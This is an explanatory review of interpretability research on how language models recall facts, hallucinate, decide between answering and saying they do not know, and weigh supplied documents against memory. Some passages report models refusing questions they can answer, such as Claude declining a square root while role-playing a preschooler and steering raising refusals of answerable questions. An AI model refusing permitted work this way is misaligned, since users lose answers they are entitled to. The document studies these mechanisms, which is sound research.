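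### Wrong answers that depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues sorted false answers by their source. A false answer is an associated hallucination if a strong learnt association with the subject drives it, and an unassociated hallucination if it hardly depends on anything the model learnt about the subject.

Cheang and colleagues illustrate an association with Barack Obama and Chicago, which often occur together in training data. A model may therefore complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although the answer is Honolulu. They pair this with "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago", which they treat as a correct answer from the same association. Obama studied elsewhere but taught law in Chicago, so "taught in the city of Chicago" would be an accurate example. For an unassociated error, they imagine a model that has no stored information about a Brenda Johnston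 and completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland".

These cities are only illustrations. The experiment used 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". The facts came from the Wikidata database. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B each completed every prompt with its most probable answer.

For each false answer, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. If P is the original set of probabilities, Q is the set after blocking, and M is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is:

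JS(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ / Mᵢ)

The divergence is zero if blocking changes nothing, and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The researchers used the average divergence for correct answers as a threshold, and classed false answers above it as associated and the rest as unassociated.

| Class | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
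| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

About 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's were associated. Associated errors were more common for famous people. Cheang and colleagues measured fame by visits to a person's Wikipedia page and divided people into three groups. In the least popular group, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%, so even there about 70% of the errors were unassociated.

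These proportions probably depend on the model. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall of scholarly references improves with model size and with how often the topic appears in the training data, and that larger models can recall references on rarer topics. At the bottom of the scale, models produce what the paper calls "templated fabrication". A model larger than LLaMA-3-8B should therefore have learnt more about the obscure people in the test and make fewer unassociated errors about them.

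Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. Corrupting the subject's state or blocking attention from it had large effects on both, in similar layers. By layer 25 of LLaMA, the last-position states for different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, and about 0.5 for unassociated errors, where 1 means that two states point in the same direction. Cheang and colleagues' explanation for the higher similarity is that little information about the subject reaches the last position in unassociated errors, so the state there mostly reflects the wording that the prompts share. The model then spreads its probability over many possible names.

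Cheang and colleagues next tested whether several kinds of detector could separate errors from correct answers. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The results for LLaMA were:

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
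|---|---|---|
| State at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last position to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| State at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Asking the same question several times did not solve the problem, because a model tends to repeat an associated error. Detectors based on agreement among the repeated answers scored 0.84 for unassociated errors but 0.62 for associated ones.

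Finally, they trained LLaMA to refuse questions it had answered wrongly while keeping its correct answers. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 28% of the questions with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. It had learnt to refuse when it had little information about the subject, which barely helped it separate associated errors from correct answers. A separate version trained on 1,000 associated errors refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

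### Whether the sorting guarantees the result

This experiment risks circularity. Cheang and colleagues define associated errors as those that change a lot when they block attention from the subject, and later report that blocking this attention affects associated errors about as strongly as it affects correct answers. The definition guarantees this result. They acknowledge the problem, but reply that corrupting the subject's state and the last position's state shows the same similarity, even though it played no part in sorting the errors.

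This only partly answers the worry, because the two interventions, though different, largely measure the same dependence. Information about the subject reaches the last position mainly through the attention that the researchers blocked. If blocking that attention changes an answer a great deal, corrupting the subject's state before the attention heads read it should do so too.

Two other results are more independent because they involve no intervention. In the middle layers, the subject's state vector was about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers, but about the same length for associated errors. The Wikipedia visits come from outside the model. Both results fit the view that the model has learnt a good deal about the subjects of associated errors and little about the subjects of unassociated errors.

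The contrast in detection scores also results partly from how the researchers sorted the errors. A detector that measured only dependence on the subject would find unassociated errors easily and miss associated ones. The low scores for associated errors are still informative because the researchers trained separate detectors on 1,000 of these errors and 1,000 correct answers. If the model's states contained a strong and simple sign of truth, those detectors would have succeeded however the errors were sorted. The best score, 0.69, could reflect a weak sign of truth or some other difference between the two groups.

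The sizes of the two classes are less certain than their existence. Because the threshold is an average, many correct answers presumably fall below it. An error just under the threshold counts as unassociated even though it depends on the subject as much as some correct answers do. Other errors may be wrongly counted as associated. Fathers and children often share a surname, so a model can guess the father's name from the subject's without having learnt anything about the family, and blocking attention from the subject's name would spoil that guess.

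The sorting also cannot distinguish a falsehood the model learnt from one it made up. If many web pages name the wrong father for someone, a model that repeats the name is giving an answer that is false but grounded in its training data, not fabricated. Cheang and colleagues did not search the training data, so they would class this answer as an associated hallucination.

### When the wrong association wins

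In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain errors as the result of competition between associations. In one of their questions, the model has to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who was associated with Warner Bros. Records but *not* with the act All-Stars. The correct answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. This may be because the training data link the record label more strongly to Clapton, although both men were associated with it.

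Suppose association r leads to the right answer and association w to the wrong one. Under certain assumptions about how training statistics carry over to the model, Tong and colleagues derive:

P(right) / P(wrong) ∝ [π(r) / π(w)] × [P(q | r) / P(q | w)]

Here π is how common each association is in training, and P(q | r) is how strongly the words of the question q go with association r. The formula treats r and w identically and has no term for which association leads to the correct answer.

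The experiments used questions about pairs of similar scientists from Hu and colleagues' dataset. Replacing the vectors of one keyword with an average vector shifted the model's preference between the two names by 0.500 on average for correct answers and 0.453 for wrong ones. The keywords were also about equally biased towards one of the two scientists in both groups. Strong associations therefore cannot explain why some answers were wrong and others correct. The groups differed more in how often pairs of keywords pushed the model towards opposite answers, which happened in 19.3% of cases for wrong answers and 13.7% for correct ones.

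To change the associations themselves, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and continued training three models on facts about them. Some facts were true of both people in a pair, but the training data included one of these facts more often for one person than for the other. As the imbalance grew, all three models came to prefer the person who appeared with that fact more often. The preference rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2. The frequency of an association in training can thus push an answer in either direction, regardless of the rest of the question.

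Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, tried to show such a takeover layer by layer. Their method converts the state at the last position into vocabulary scores at each layer, keeps the highest-scoring words, and replaces words in the prompt to see which of them the others depend on. For a prompt where "river" shows that "bank" means the side of a river, the top words in Qwen3-0.6B were still about rivers at layer 15. By layers 23 and 27, words such as "money" and "finance" had replaced them, and the model answered as if the prompt were about a financial bank. In another example, the prompt described the little-known entrepreneur Elon Ganor, and the model named Elon Musk.

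Here "hallucination" means a wrong answer to a prompt whose wording determines the right answer. Bhatia and colleagues scored how closely the model's state matched words that fitted the intended meaning, and found that errors were less common when this score was high (r = −0.863). This correlation is less impressive than it looks because they measured the score at the final layer, where the state directly determines the output, so a state that matches the wrong meaning will almost inevitably give the wrong answer. The shift across earlier layers is better evidence of how the error develops, but the main tests used models with at most about a billion parameters.

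### Right answers that the model does not give

If associations compete, the right answer may be present inside the model without being the output. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for such cases in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 factual questions. They counted a failure whenever the model did not rank the first token of the correct answer above every other token. For each failure, they tried to decode that first token from the middle layers. They counted it as readable if it scored higher than the first tokens of other answers of the same type, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

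Three decoding methods found the right answer in some of the failures. Depending on the model, the simplest found it in 23% to 42% of failures, the second in 33% to 43%, and the third in 27% to 31%. A control version of the third method, trained on randomly chosen answers labeled as correct, found it in only 10% to 15%. The methods often disagreed about which failures contained a readable answer, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16%. No single method's results are therefore enough to conclude that the model knew the answer.

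A token wins if its final score z is higher than that of its strongest rival:

margin = z(correct token) − z(strongest alternative)

Ruscio and Thompson edited the final state so that its support for the correct token equalled the median level in successful answers. This put the correct token first in 83% to 92% of failures, while a random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. The edit requires knowing the right answer in advance, and it also worked on failures where the answer was not readable. Its success therefore shows that raising support for the correct token was enough to correct most failures, but not that the model had learnt the fact.

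Even so, only 31% to 38% of the failures ended in a correct full answer. Many names start with the same token, so a model can produce the right first token and still continue with the wrong name.

Changing the wording of the prompt gives better evidence that a fact was in the weights. For each model, Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 cases in which the model answered a question correctly with one format or instruction but failed the same question with another. They copied the state at the last position, about three quarters of the way through the layers, from the successful run into the failed one. The model then produced the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the copied state came from a successful answer to a different question. The successful wording had led the model to retrieve information specific to that fact, which was too weak under the other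 wording.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the same contrast to classify errors. It calls an error a "semantic illusion" if the model can answer the same or an equivalent question correctly without further training, and a "confabulation" if no change at the time of answering helps. It suggests that confabulations occur because the fact is missing from the model's memory or out of reach. This is hard to test because nobody can try every possible change.

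### Recall with written reasoning

Models that reason before they answer get more than one chance to retrieve a fact. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. They used two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Most of the questions need no step-by-step solution, but reasoning still helped. When allowed up to 100 attempts at each question, the models found correct answers with reasoning on that they almost never found with it off.

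Part of the benefit came from extra calculation alone. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, very long repetitions made the results worse, and no length worked as well as real reasoning.

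The rest came largely from related facts. Without reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered wrongly when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that gave the answer, put the remaining facts into the prompt and switched reasoning off. The model again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king.

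A model can also invent the facts it uses in this way. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash check each intermediate fact separately, this time with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct in 41.4% of cases when all the intermediate facts were true, but in 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so these drops alone do not show that one causes the other. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared attempts at the same question, using questions that had at least ten attempts with only true facts and ten with a false one. They plotted the two groups' success rates against each other. Equal rates would give a slope of 1, and the fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. This suggests that false facts are still associated with worse answers to the same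 question, but that much of the original drop was due to difficulty.

Once the model has written an intermediate fact, attention heads can read it just as they read a leaflet in the prompt. If the model invented that fact, a final answer based on it will agree with text in the context, but that text adds no independent support for the answer.

### Which errors share the route

The evidence supports different conclusions for different kinds of error:

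| Kind of error | Does the answer depend on what the model learnt about the subject? | How it differs from correct recall |
|---|---|---|
| Learnt falsehood | Yes | Only the training text was wrong |
| Associated hallucination | Yes | An association with the subject leads to the wrong attribute |
| Unassociated hallucination | Hardly | General patterns, such as common names, largely determine the answer |
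| Answer based on an invented intermediate fact | It can | The model reads part of its basis from its own text |

Cases where the right answer can be decoded but the model outputs a different one do not need their own row, because this question concerns where the output answer came from. An extraction error in Yu and colleagues' sense is likely to be an associated hallucination, since the subject tends to be strongly linked to the wrong answer. An enrichment error is more likely to be an unassociated hallucination.

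Good evidence supports the claim that one mechanism produces both correct answers and associated errors, at least for short questions and moderately sized models. The same link between Obama and Chicago, for example, can produce a right answer to one question about Obama and a wrong answer to another. The explanations of individual answers still differ, because a different association determines each one.

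Cheang and colleagues conclude that unassociated errors come from a different internal process. This is plausible if one compares the components that supply the answer, because information about the subject contributes little to these errors. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that hallucination has no single mechanism. However, in the wrong answers it studied on one set of factual questions, the components that retrieve facts were still active but did not work together as they do in correct answers.

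Cheang and colleagues' measure is continuous, and they chose the threshold that divides it. An unassociated error could come from a separate route, or from the ordinary route when the early layers retrieve little information about the subject to pass on. In a chat model, another mechanism affects whether the model answers in that situation or responds that it does not know.

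## How a model decides to answer or to say it does not know

A model can complete a sentence about someone it has learnt nothing about. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with "Pickleball". When they instead asked the model which sport Batkin plays, as a user would ask an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

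The model behaves differently because of fine-tuning, the further training that turns a program for continuing text into an assistant. In ordinary text, a sentence like this one nearly always ends with a sport, so a guess is a reasonable continuation. Fine-tuning trains the assistant not to guess. Lindsey and colleagues therefore looked for the mechanism that stops the model from making up an answer, and for the reason this mechanism sometimes fails.

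### Features and attribution graphs

The individual units of a network are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the model's activity in terms of features, patterns that often respond to something recognisable, such as a person's name or a type of question. Each feature has an activation, a number that is zero when the feature is off. Only about a hundred features are on at any one token.

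An attribution graph is a map of which features raised or lowered which others, and finally the output, on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, compute it in four steps:

1. They train a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It reads the residual stream at each layer, switches on a few features, and uses them to reproduce the output of the MLPs at that layer and later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
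2. They run the original model on one prompt and add "error nodes" for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. They also fix the attention patterns, meaning how much each position reads from each other position, at the values the original model used.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. They prune the graph, which typically removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes but only about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.

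With the attention patterns fixed, the contributions in the third step simply add up. If a(s) is the activation of feature s, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to a later feature t, then:

contribution of s to t = a(s) × w(s→t)

total input to t = Σₛ a(s) × w(s→t)

A feature switches on only if its total input exceeds a threshold. In an example with invented numbers, features for assistant dialogue contribute +5 to a "can't answer" feature, which is enough to switch it on. If a "known answer" feature with an activation of 4 connects to it with a weight of −2, that connection contributes −8. The total falls to −3, and the "can't answer" feature switches off.

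Researchers label the features by looking at the texts that activate them, and group related ones by hand. The graph describes the substitute model, which might work differently from the original, so it provides only hypotheses about the original. To test these, researchers raise or lower the activation of a group of features in the original model and measure how the output changes.

### Four prompts

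The first prompt was the question about Michael Batkin. Sports features pushed the model towards naming a sport, but "can't answer" features outweighed them. In other texts, the "can't answer" features are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says it has too little information. On this prompt, features that respond to almost any assistant dialogue activated them directly, which suggests that the "can't answer" features are on by default. "Unknown name" features added to this activation, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. When the researchers boosted "known answer" and "known entity" features, the model stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

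The researchers had found those features with the second prompt, a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays. The model answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated the "known entity" and "known answer" features, and these suppressed the "can't answer" features, which were weaker than on the first prompt or off. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features, the model sometimes responded with words suggesting uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". However, boosting the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse.

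The third prompt asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a researcher on the study. The model replied that it could not confidently name one. The "can't answer" features were active, supported by two "unknown name" features, and none of the "known answer" features was active. Boosting the "known answer" features suppressed both other groups and made the model invent a paper, and stronger boosts had stronger effects. Batson is real and has written papers, so the default refusal depends on whether the model recognises a name rather than whether the person exists.

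The fourth prompt asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. Without intervention, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly than in that prompt, and they suppressed the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. When the researchers substantially reduced the activity of the "known answer" and "known entity" features, both suppressed groups became more active and the model eventually refused to answer.

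The features that let the model answer correctly about Jordan also let it answer wrongly about Karpathy, because they respond to a familiar name even when the model cannot recall the particular fact. The false answer therefore did not need a separate process for producing falsehoods. If the model had named one of Karpathy's real papers, his familiar name would presumably have switched off the refusal in the same way.

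### Why this answer, and why any answer

The features that switch off a refusal do not determine what the model says next. Why the model named this paper rather than another is a different contrastive question from why it named a paper rather than refusing.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how a smaller, 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% probability. The words "plays" and "sport" raised the probability of sports in general, while Jordan's name raised that of basketball and lowered that of football. Suppressing the features for either "sport" or "Michael Jordan" greatly reduced the score for basketball but had much less effect on the other group of features, so the two paths run largely in parallel. With an unknown name, only the path from "plays" and "sport" contributes much.

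The two questions have separate answers in each of these cases:

| Case | Why this content? | Why not a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan: "Basketball" | The model has linked Jordan with basketball | A familiar name suppressed "can't answer" |
| Karpathy: the wrong paper | The model probably linked Karpathy with deep learning, and deep learning with a famous paper | A familiar name suppressed "can't answer" |
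| Batkin, with features boosted: a random sport | The question calls for a sport | The researchers suppressed "can't answer" |
| Batkin, as a plain sentence: "Pickleball" | The sentence calls for a sport | Without assistant dialogue, little would activate "can't answer" |

For Jordan, the same learnt information largely explains both why the model answers and what it says. With a fabricated answer, whatever explains the content may also be present when the model refuses. In the blank version of the museum example, the model has learnt that many museums close at five, whether it answers "5 p.m." or says it doesn't know. That pattern explains why it answers five rather than four, but not why it answers at all. If the model recognises the Fenwick Museum's name but doesn't know its hours, it could make the same mistake as with Karpathy.

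A model can also refuse a question it is able to answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku played a preschool student and was asked for the square root of 27. It replied "I don't know!" and suggested playing with blocks. Without the role, or as a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3. In the attribution graph, features for role-playing as a child and a feature for hard problems both strengthened the "I don't know" response. The hard-problem feature was also active when the model played a graduate student, so it did not cause a refusal by itself. When the model played a preschooler and was asked for the square root of 25, the feature was inactive and the model answered. Boosting the feature in that case made a refusal more likely.

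### Features for known and unknown names

Four months before the Claude study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had reported similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They dropped the cases in between.

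For each feature, they measured how often it was active at the last token of a name and calculated a separation score:

score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

For known-entity features, they reversed the subtraction. They then chose the features whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest, so that a feature for unknown athletes alone would not qualify. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the chosen unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

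Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect refusals by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's internal state. Boosting the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Boosting the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but made the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

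The features came from the base version of Gemma, before fine-tuning, yet they affected whether the chat version refused. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reused a signal the model already had. This would explain why Claude, when continuing plain text, can fail to recognise Batkin's name and still name a sport. The signal would already be there, but only the assistant would have learnt to respond to it by refusing.

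They also found that recognition affects recall. The attention heads that extract facts about a subject attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Boosting the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known names, and boosting the known-entity feature increased it. An unfamiliar name can therefore make a refusal more likely and also weaken the retrieval of facts in the second and third stages of recall. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs hold the attention patterns fixed, so they could not have shown this effect.

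Besides name recognition, Ferrando and colleagues found another relevant signal, a feature active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. Among questions a chat model answered, this feature separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. Such a signal could in principle catch some errors about familiar names that recognition alone would miss.

### Whether the model normally uses these features

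Steering shows that a feature can change an answer, but it may alter the feature much more than ever happens naturally. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the model's internal state vector. Lindsey and colleagues also needed changes that were large compared with the features' original activations, and took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested Ferrando and colleagues' features at natural strengths. Strong steering with the unknown-entity feature raised refusals from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities, reproducing the original result. They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance, while setting it far above that range raised them by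 12 points.

They then paired questions about known and unknown entities and swapped only the feature's value between the two questions. "Installing" copies the value from the unknown entity's question into the known entity's question, which should make the model refuse more often. "Removing" does the reverse. A score of 1 means the swap accounts for all of the natural difference in refusals, and 0 means it accounts for none.

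Che and Li also tested a broader measure of familiarity, the average difference between the model's states for known and unknown names:

| What they exchanged | Installing | Removing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's unknown-entity feature | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemma's known-entity feature | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gemma's average difference | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama's average difference | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four single-feature results was clearly different from zero. The broader measure had larger effects, but in opposite ways. In Llama, its value was almost enough to produce the refusals, yet removing it changed little, perhaps because other parts of the model carried the same information and compensated.

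Another test used things with both a common and a rare name, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free", also called "BFP4F". The model was 11.2 points more accurate with the common names. Copying the model's full state at the common name to the rare name recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. The state at the name therefore carries the relevant information, but the known-entity feature is at most a small part of it.

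The features may still have a role despite these results. Ferrando and colleagues had also edited Gemma's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. That edit acts at every layer and token, whereas Che and Li's exchange acts at one place. Che and Li also removed a different direction, which controls refusals of instructions. Refusals fell by 6 points when they removed it at one place and by 45 when they removed it everywhere. Recognition may be spread over many tokens and features, so that no single one matters much.

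Che and Li's doubt also applies to the experiments on Claude, because those interventions were strong too, although Che and Li did not test Claude or Lindsey and colleagues' groups of features. There is good evidence that familiarity can control whether a model answers, but weaker evidence that these particular features normally do so.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, likewise found no small set of features responsible for recognition. Its experiments boosted 4,697 features on the Michael Batkin prompt that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Batkin. Setting them to twice their usual strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the model's top answer, but at five times the usual strength the probability fell to 1.6% and the output broke down. In Arabic, the corresponding features for Jordan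 worked at normal strength and failed at double strength. This is limited evidence about recognition, since the features active for Jordan presumably include many about basketball, and boosting them supplies the answer along with the familiarity. Boosting general features in Claude, which led it to name random sports, better separates familiarity from knowledge of the answer.

Removing the same 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by about as much. The model was a base model that doesn't refuse by default, so the test could not confirm or refute the default-refusal part of the Claude circuit.

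Che and Li cite two other mixed results from 2026. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction that detects invented entities can differ from the one that controls refusals. Vicentino found that steering single features in a Qwen model did not bring its confidence closer to its accuracy, and that removing several features increased hallucination.

Attribution graphs also have limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published examples that had worked. The largest substitute for the 18-layer model, run without error nodes, chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. Researchers from five organisations have since reproduced many findings on small models. In their joint review, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, they describe the graphs as traces of single prompts rather than general algorithms,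 and report that error nodes often stop researchers from tracing important paths. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds calculations about attention that the graphs had lacked.

### Refusing by default or answering by default

Research on other models suggests a different starting point. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and compared the scores of two possible first tokens:

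margin = z(strongest token that begins an answer) − z(strongest token that begins a refusal)

In 97.6% of cases, the sign of this margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer. On average, 27% of unanswerable questions had a positive margin, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues then identified the attention heads and MLPs that most affect the margin, about 5% of the components in a typical model. Support for answering built up through the earlier layers, while support for refusing mostly arrived in the last fifth and was often too weak to reverse the margin. Moderately strengthening the components that favour refusal reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised refusals of answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even strengthening them a thousandfold did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions.

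The components that favour answering apparently also help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When the researchers removed these components, the model switched from refusing to answering far more often (31.7%) than from answering to refusing (3.4%), and the margin became worse at separating the two kinds of question.

In this account, the model tends to answer unless a late correction stops it, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to refuse unless it recognises the subject. Both accounts may be right, because they concern different models and questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and questions whose supporting text was missing, and an unfamiliar name is not usually the problem in either kind.

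The default also depends on fine-tuning. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) tested four families of models, including ones adapted to Polish, and found internal signals that separated real entities from invented ones. Only Gemma-4 ever refused to answer, which it did 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real athletes, writers and musicians. The Polish-adapted models had more finely graded familiarity signals than Gemma-4 but never refused. When one of them invents a fact about an unknown person, it does so because its training never connected the signal of unfamiliarity to a refusal, not because a familiar name suppressed a refusal mechanism.

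## Answers read from a supplied text and answers recalled from memory

In most of the experiments on recall and refusal, the context held little more than a question. In practice, the context often includes a document that the user uploaded or a search program added, and users expect the answer to come from it. This suggests a simple rule that the model reads the answer if the context describes the thing asked about, and otherwise recalls an answer or makes one up. If this rule held, checking the text would be enough to tell which mechanism had produced an answer.

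Models sometimes override a document that contains the right answer, and sometimes take an answer from an irrelevant passage. The source of an answer is hardest to identify when the document and the weights support the same answer, because the output doesn't show which one the model used.

### How a model copies from a document

To find the attention heads that copy, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answered. They counted a head as copying a token if the position it attended to most was in the needle and held the same token that the model was about to write. Each head then gets a score:

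retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copied / all tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues defined retrieval heads as those with an average score of at least 0.1, and only about 3% to 6% of heads in each model qualified.

One needle was the claim that eating a sandwich in Dolores Park is the ideal way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. When the researchers disabled some of the retrieval heads, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park. When they disabled all of them, the answer was to visit the Golden Gate Bridge. This answer was fluent, but it presumably came from what the model had learnt about the city, even though the needle was still in the context. Disabling other heads at random had much less effect.

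Disabling Mistral-7B's retrieval heads made little difference when the model answered test questions directly from memory. It made results much worse when the model reasoned in writing first, because the model then has to keep reading the question and its own earlier steps. Reading and recall therefore rely on partly different components.

The components that copy also change during a single answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that about 13 heads in Llama 3.1 8B were copying at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once. Disabling whichever heads were copying at each step did far more damage than disabling the same number of heads with the highest average scores. Part of this difference comes from the method, which selects heads that are attending to the token the model is about to write. Even so, monitoring a short, fixed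 list of heads would miss much of the copying.

### When the document and the weights disagree

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested models on prompts where copying from the text and recalling from memory give different answers. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 gave the false word from the prompt in 96% of cases and the true one in 4%. The larger Pythia gave the true word in 30% of cases.

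The heads that contributed most to the true answer, "Apple", did so by attending to the false word, "Google", and lowering its score. Ortu and colleagues multiplied this attention by five in two such heads in GPT-2 and three in Pythia, and the share of true answers rose to 50% in both models. A model can therefore give the remembered answer because it copies less from the text, even if its recall is no stronger.

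*Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, a 2025 reproduction, found that these heads also suppress the true word when the prompt contains a true statement. They therefore do not detect falsehoods, and although they help the model when the text is wrong, they hinder it otherwise.

In a second reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) confirmed the main results for GPT-2 and Pythia but found much less specialisation among attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Changing that model's most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. In GPT-2, the prompt's wording mattered as much as the heads. Turning the second half of the prompt into a question raised the share of true answers from about 5% to 50% without any change inside the model.

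Dotsinski and colleagues also found that over half of the prompts for GPT-2 were about vehicles or electronics. Nearly all of these were questions about which company makes a product, and most of the product names began with the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator". A model can answer such a question by copying the company's name from it, but the answer still counts as recall in the experiment.

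Another early account, *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), divided attention heads in the later layers into "memory heads" and "context heads", and removed heads of one kind to make a model rely on either its memory or the supplied text. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that these roles are not fixed. Using questions about capital cities, they picked the four heads in Gemma 2B whose removal most raised the probability of the document's answer when a single sentence contradicted the fact. When a coherent paragraph contradicted it, removing two of the four lowered that probability instead, by 0.17 and 0.13.

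Interventions on several heads can also work against each other. When the model was given a coherent false paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most effective head raised this to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) therefore warns that changing one head may not reliably steer a model towards either source. Copying starts from the document's tokens and recall from the weights, but some heads affect both.

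It is easier to make a model copy from the document than to make it recall an answer from memory. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for relevant and irrelevant documents, and added multiples of it. Adding three times the difference at any of several places in the prompt was enough to induce copying. Restoring recall took thirty times the difference, worked only at the tokens of the document's false answer, and made the output less fluent. At best, it recovered the remembered answer for 66% of one set of questions in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in a smaller OLMo model.

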